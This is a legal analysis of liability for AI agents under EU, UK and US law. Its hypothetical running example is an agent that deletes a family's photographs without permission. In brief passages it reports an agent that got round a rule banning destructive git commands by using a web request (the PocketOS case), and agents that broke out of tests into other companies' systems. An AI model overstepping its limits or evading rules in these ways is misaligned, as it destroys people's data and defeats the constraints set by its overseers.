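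Article 4 of the directive includes software in its definition of a product. The directive's recitals explain its aims and help courts interpret the articles. Recital 13 explains that software is a product whether it is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as an online service, and that the provider of an AI system is its manufacturer. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a service in its California filings, but that description would do little to keep it outside the directive.

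Under Recital 13, information is not a product. An Austrian newspaper once advised readers to leave grated horseradish on a painful joint for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held in VI v Krone-Verlag (2021) that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer could argue that a wrong answer is information in the same sense. The user would reply that the chatbot is software and the answer is evidence of how it works. The recital doesn't settle that dispute, but the dispute won't arise for the file agent, because the agent destroys the photographs itself.

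If one company makes the model and another builds it into an agent, the owner may be able to claim against both. But under Article 11, the model's developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design. A developer whose model follows instructions 99.995% of the time could therefore argue that the defect was the agent's missing permission check. If the model was free, open-source software that nobody supplied commercially, the owner can claim only against the agent's maker.

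### Which products, and from when

The directive covers products that a company first places on the market or puts into service from 9 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December 2026", and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives that date. The 1985 directive continues to apply only to products from before 9 December, so neither law would have covered a product that went on sale on 9 December. The EU corrected the wording to "after 8 December" in May 2026.

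It is harder to tell whether the old or new law covers software that people already use. Suppose a developer launched a photo agent in 2025 and replaces the model inside it in March 2027. Recital 40 treats a substantially modified product as new from the moment of the modification, so the agent would come under the new directive if the replacement counted as substantial. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial only if the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee it and it changes or increases the danger. A replacement model that simply deleted fewer photographs would probably leave the agent under the old law.

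The directive takes effect through national law, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved its bill a year before that deadline. Some states may well be late, as France was when it put the 1985 directive into national law in 1998, almost ten years after the deadline. The Court of Justice held in Faccini Dori v Recreb (1994) that people can't rely on a directive against a private company until their state has put it into national law. Someone who lost photographs in a country that missed the deadline would have to rely on the old national law or seek compensation from the state. Judges must interpret the old law in line with the new directive as far as its wording allows.

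### The circumstances in Article 7

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than EU or national law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances. The 1985 directive named the product's presentation, its reasonably expected use and the time of supply. The new one has a longer list, and several additions affect AI agents:

| Circumstance in Article 7 | How it could matter for a family's photo agent |
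|---|---|
| Any ability to learn or gain features after sale | The agent might stop asking because of what it remembers about the owner |
| The effect of other products used with it | An online photo store might erase files permanently as soon as the agent sends the command |
| The moment when the product left the manufacturer's control | A developer that can still update the agent can't rely on the standards of the launch date |
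| Safety requirements and recalls | A recall is relevant, but does not create a presumption of a defect |
| The needs of the intended users | An agent for people with poor eyesight may need a more noticeable request for approval |
| The failure of a product whose purpose is to prevent damage | A separate program that blocks unapproved deletions would be hard to defend after letting one through |

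Recital 32, which explains the entry on learning, concludes that a manufacturer who designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Read literally, this would make the manufacturer liable for all such harm and make the test of defect redundant.

A narrower reading fits the text better. The sentence follows one about products that learn after sale, and "develop" suggests a change. A recital also can't override the articles, which still require a defect. On this reading, recital 32 mainly stops a developer from arguing that the behaviour didn't exist when it supplied the product. Suppose an agent with a memory records that its owner has approved 200 deletions of blurred pictures, and starts deleting them without asking. Its developer can't defend itself by arguing that the agent learned to do this after it was supplied.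 But the file agent's weights don't change, and its tendency to delete was there from the start, so this part of the recital adds little to the owner's case.

Another part of recital 32 is more helpful to an owner because it refers to a legitimate expectation that manufacturers will design software to prevent hazardous behaviour. The owner could use that to argue that people are entitled to expect a permission check, even if no developer can make the model follow instructions every time.

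Warnings protect a developer less under the directive than under Geistfeld's American test. According to recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A notice that the agent deletes without asking in 1 run in 20,000 would still be part of the product's presentation, but it would not decide the case. The recital also counts some careless behaviour, including lapses of concentration, as foreseeable use. A developer therefore probably has to plan for a user who approves forty requests without reading them, although Article 13 allows a court to reduce compensation when the injured person was at fault.

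### Access to the developer's records

A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who can see a document.

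Recital 42 extends this duty to documents the defendant must create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. This could be very useful to the photo owner. If the developer has millions of logs but no table of violation rates, a court could order it to produce one, broken down by type of folder. An order to rerun the model thousands of times would probably go too far, because those results don't exist yet.

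The court presumes that a product is defective if the developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage in question, such as a legal duty to keep logs. The file agent's developer probably has no such duty, since the agent isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act. The developer could then keep few logs and have little to disclose, but this would be risky because a lack of records could help the claimant show that proof was excessively difficult.

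### Obvious malfunctions

A court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The directive does not define "malfunction", but recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes, and explains that claimants should not have to prove a defect whose existence nobody disputes.

The file agent's developer would dispute this and could argue, like the maker of a diagnostic test, that an error within its declared rate is normal performance. But a known failure rate can't be enough to make a failure normal. Bottlers have long known that a few bottles will burst, and a careful one could estimate how many, yet an exploding bottle is still an obvious malfunction.

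People can see that something is wrong with an exploding bottle without knowing how often bottles explode. The same is true of an agent that deletes a photograph without asking, even though its owner has switched on "ask before deleting". Many other errors are harder to classify. If the agent files a picture of a dog under "cats", an observer would need to know how accurate such software usually is before calling the mistake a malfunction. The observer would need the same information about a scanning tool that misses a small tumour, since radiologists miss some too.

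The instruction must also be clear. Cursor's rule in the PocketOS case banned destructive git commands, but the agent used a web request instead. A claimant who has to rely on a rule's purpose rather than its wording will struggle to show that breaking it was an obvious malfunction. The owner of the photographs would also have to prove that the setting was on and that nobody in the family had approved the deletion, which is another reason to ask for the logs.

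A developer could object that this reasoning is circular, because a deletion is a malfunction only if the agent was not supposed to make it, which is the point in dispute. The objection is fair when the product came with no clear promise. Here the developer supplied a setting with a plain meaning, so the court does not have to invent a standard.

The developer can rebut the presumption by persuading the court that an agent with this violation rate is as safe as people are entitled to expect. Evidence of careful training would not help, because the directive doesn't require fault. Evidence that all comparable agents fail about as often might help, unless rival products block unapproved deletions with ordinary code. Without the presumption, the owner would have to prove that the agent was defective.

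### Machine learning and excessive difficulty

Article 10(4) contains a broader presumption. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. The difficulty must remain after the defendant has disclosed its evidence.

Many claims about AI should meet the condition on difficulty of proof. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and claimants don't have to explain how the system's features make their case harder to prove. But complexity alone doesn't create a presumption of defect. The claimant still has to show that the defect or causal link is likely, and the difficulty must concern that particular point.

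A log that records the delete command may make it easy to prove that the file agent caused the loss. Deciding how safe people are entitled to expect the agent to be requires a difficult value judgment. Expertise in neural networks wouldn't show how many lost photographs a family should have to tolerate, so technical complexity is a poor reason to presume the answer.

The presumption would be more useful if the deletions clustered. Suppose the developer's records show 50 unapproved deletions in a million runs, but 12 in the 3,000 runs on folders of scanned albums. That is eighty times the overall rate, and nobody can explain why. An owner with scanned albums would have good evidence that something is wrong, and a court could presume the rest. The presumption could also help someone who says that months of conversation with a chatbot made them ill, since proving the causal link might mean explaining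 how the model works.

The presumption's value will vary between countries. German courts normally require something close to certainty. If the evidence suggests a 70% chance that the agent deleted the photographs and a 30% chance that the owner did, the owner would probably lose under the ordinary German standard but could win with the presumption. Irish courts require only that a fact be more likely than not, so the owner might not need the presumption there.

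### Family photographs and company databases

Only natural persons can claim under the European Union's directive, and Article 6 limits them to three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for professional purposes

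The deleted photographs clearly qualify as data, so their owner doesn't have to prove that they are property, as an owner in England would. The owner can recover the cost of restoring them. But under recital 20 there may be no material loss if a free backup exists, and compensation for sentimental value depends on national law. An owner who proves every part of the claim might therefore recover only the €300 charged by a data recovery firm. The developer can't reduce that sum through its terms of use, because Article 15 forbids contractual limits on liability.

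The rules on mixed professional and private use are stricter for data than for physical property. A freelance designer who uses a laptop for both work and films can claim for it if a defective charger destroys it, but can't claim for an address book of clients and relatives that an AI agent deletes. According to Recital 22, the stricter rule is meant to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits.

A loss like PocketOS's would fall outside the directive even if it happened in Europe in 2027, because PocketOS is a company and used its database for business. The rental businesses that lost access to their bookings suffered economic loss, which the directive doesn't cover by itself. Their customers were private individuals, but waiting for a rental car is not one of the three kinds of damage the directive covers. Railway also recovered the data, which would have reduced the claim even if the database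 had been for private use.

So a developer can be strictly liable if its agent erases a family album, but not if the same agent runs the same command on a company's only database. The usual justification, that businesses can negotiate contracts and buy insurance, is weak for a small business that has to accept an AI vendor's standard terms. Such a business can still sue for negligence or breach of contract, because the directive doesn't affect those claims.

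### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, partly for losses like these. It would have applied to fault-based claims, covering companies as well as individuals and any damage that national law compensates. Covington's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* explains that it would have kept each country's rules on fault and made fault and causation easier to prove. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* reports that courts could have requested evidence from AI providers.

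The proposed presumption of causation worked in this order:

1. The claimant showed that the defendant had broken a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage.
2. The claimant showed that the breach had probably influenced what the AI system did or failed to do.
3. The claimant proved that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, had caused the damage.
4. The court presumed that the breach had caused the output or failure, unless the defendant showed otherwise.

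For systems that weren't high-risk, the court would have presumed the link only if proving it was excessively difficult.

A business using the file agent would still have had to show that the developer was careless. If the developer had left out a permission check, the presumption would have added little, because a check stops most unapproved deletions and the causal link is easy to see. The presumption would have mattered much more if the developer had trained the model badly. If better training would only have halved the violation rate, there is a 50% chance that it would have prevented the deletion, and without the presumption the business would normally lose its case. With it, the developer would have had to disprove the link between the poor training and the deletion.

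The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop its proposed AI Liability Directive because there was "No foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, objected that the AI Act tries to prevent harm, while the directive dealt with harm after it happened. Other members welcomed the withdrawal. Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”* reports that the Parliament's consumer affairs committee rejected the text in May 2025 by 32 votes to 15.

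The withdrawal became official in October 2025 (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). In December, the legal affairs committee voted overwhelmingly against challenging it in court. *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that progressive members gave up the challenge partly to protect another lawsuit.

### The October 2026 debate in the European Parliament

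The subject came up again after AI agents broke out of tests and into other companies' systems in 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Uuk said that several members of the European Parliament, including Voss, saw gaps in the law covering harm to people or European businesses from companies' experiments. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had argued that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents.

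The Parliament debated global AI rules on 22 October 2026, and much of the argument was about liability within the EU. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring it back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered testing and development. She compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger, who has to pay for the damage.

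Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, and accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" while European developers fall behind American and Chinese ones. Jozef Síkela, representing the Commission, said it had supported the liability directive but national governments were very reluctant. According to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Síkela also pointed to the AI Act and the new product directive, which already cover parts of the problem.

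The comparison with a phone charger is a weaker argument for a new law than van Sparrentak suggested. From 9 December, an AI agent that destroys a family's files is subject to the same directive as a charger that burns their kitchen. The directive doesn't make either product's maker liable to a company whose files or office are destroyed. The stronger argument for a new law concerns the people and businesses that the directive leaves out, and tests of models not yet on the market.

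Kokalari's reply doesn't address that argument. As Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Tech Policy Press, a fine can punish a company without compensating its victims. The best reason for delay is that no court has applied the new product directive yet, so nobody knows how large the remaining gap is. But even years of rulings won't show how courts would treat a company's claim for a lost database, because the directive will never cover such claims. Reviving the 2022 text would help that company only if somebody had been careless. The Parliament study that Covington describes goes further by proposing strict liability for harm from high-risk AI systems, with no need to prove fault.

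### The Law Commission's consultation

Britain could follow the EU on software. The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026. Its paper *Product liability* provisionally proposes that AI systems count as products however the supplier delivers them, and that people be able to claim for destroyed data. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to send its recommendations to Parliament late that year.

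It also proposes a clearer and more structured framework for deciding what counts as a defect, because it is unclear what courts should consider. Burton and Hickinbottom, for example, disagreed about whether a court may consider how easily the producer could have avoided a risk. A framework that allowed this would let the file agent's owner rely on the missing permission check. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) raised the concern that people might have no claim for some hidden defects in new technology, because courts assess a defect as of the date of supply.

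The commission would keep the test of defect but add a rebuttable presumption and a way of sharing risk where there are "exceptional evidential difficulties". The word "exceptional" could make this narrower than the EU's rule, because if most AI cases are difficult to prove, a judge might decide that an ordinary one is not exceptional.

One way to share the risk would be to award compensation in proportion to the probability that the defect caused the loss. Suppose a hundred owners have each lost photographs worth £1,000, the logs are gone, and the evidence suggests that a defective agent deleted 40% of the files and the owners deleted the rest. Under the ordinary rule, each owner has to show that the agent was more likely than not responsible, so none would win, although the agent caused about £40,000 of damage. Proportional compensation would give each owner £400, so the developer would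 pay for roughly the damage its agent did. If the agent's share were 60%, the ordinary rule would make the developer pay £100,000 for about £60,000 of damage.

That would suit a product whose failures are clear only in statistics. But owners who lost their files because of the agent would recover only part of their loss, and owners who deleted their own files would receive something too.

The British government has also promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on the commission's review. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, notes that the pledge was one bullet point in a 166-page budget document, and that nobody has said whether it would let victims sue.

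### The AI LEAD Act and the SAFE AI Act

American proposals differ more sharply in how they treat defects. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

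The bill would therefore settle whether a model is a product, but not when it is defective. The file agent's customer would no longer have to argue over whether the agent is a product or a service, but would still need to show, for example, that a confirmation step would have made the design safer. The violation rate would matter as much as it does under state law.

Several senators from both parties have since called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They want to give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

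The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, the draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A claimant would have to show what the model did, whom it harmed and that the action was unintended, but would not need to discuss safer designs or public expectations.

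| Law or proposal | Basis of liability | If the file agent deletes a family's photographs | If it deletes a company's database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 2024/2853 | Defect, with presumptions | Covered, and the developer may have to justify the missing check | Not covered |
| AI Liability Directive, withdrawn | Fault, with a presumed causal link | Covered if the developer was careless and national law compensates the loss | The same |
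| Law Commission's proposals | Defect, with a presumption and shared risk | Covered | Uncertain, because the present Act protects only private property |
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly defect | Covered if the design or warnings were inadequate and the loss counts as harm | The same |
| Strict liability in the Parliament study | Harm from a high-risk AI system | Probably not covered, because the agent isn't high-risk | The same |
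| SAFE AI Act draft | An unintended action against a third party | Covered only if the photographs belong to an outsider | Probably covers outsiders whose data was in it, but not the customer |

Without the test of defect, courts would not have to decide whether 1 in 20,000 is an acceptable rate. The developer would pay for each covered deletion, so a lower rate would mean fewer payments. But courts would have to decide what "unintended" means. If they looked only at the developer's stated aims, Geistfeld's perfection tax would recur, because a developer that had never told its agent to ask before deleting could claim to have had no particular intention about deletions. Congress could avoid this by treating an action as unintended unless the user or the owner of the files had authorised it.

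The limit to third parties also weakens the incentive to prevent deletions. In the earlier invented example, the file agent makes 50 unapproved deletions in a million runs each month, at $4,000 each. If one deletion in ten destroys an outsider's files, the developer would owe $20,000 a month under the draft, or 2 cents a run. A confirmation step that stopped 90% of the deletions would save the developer 1.8 cents a run in liability, but would save customers and outsiders a total of 18 cents a run. If the step cost 5 cents a run, it would cost the developer more than it saved in liability, so the developer would add it only if customers were willing to pay for it.
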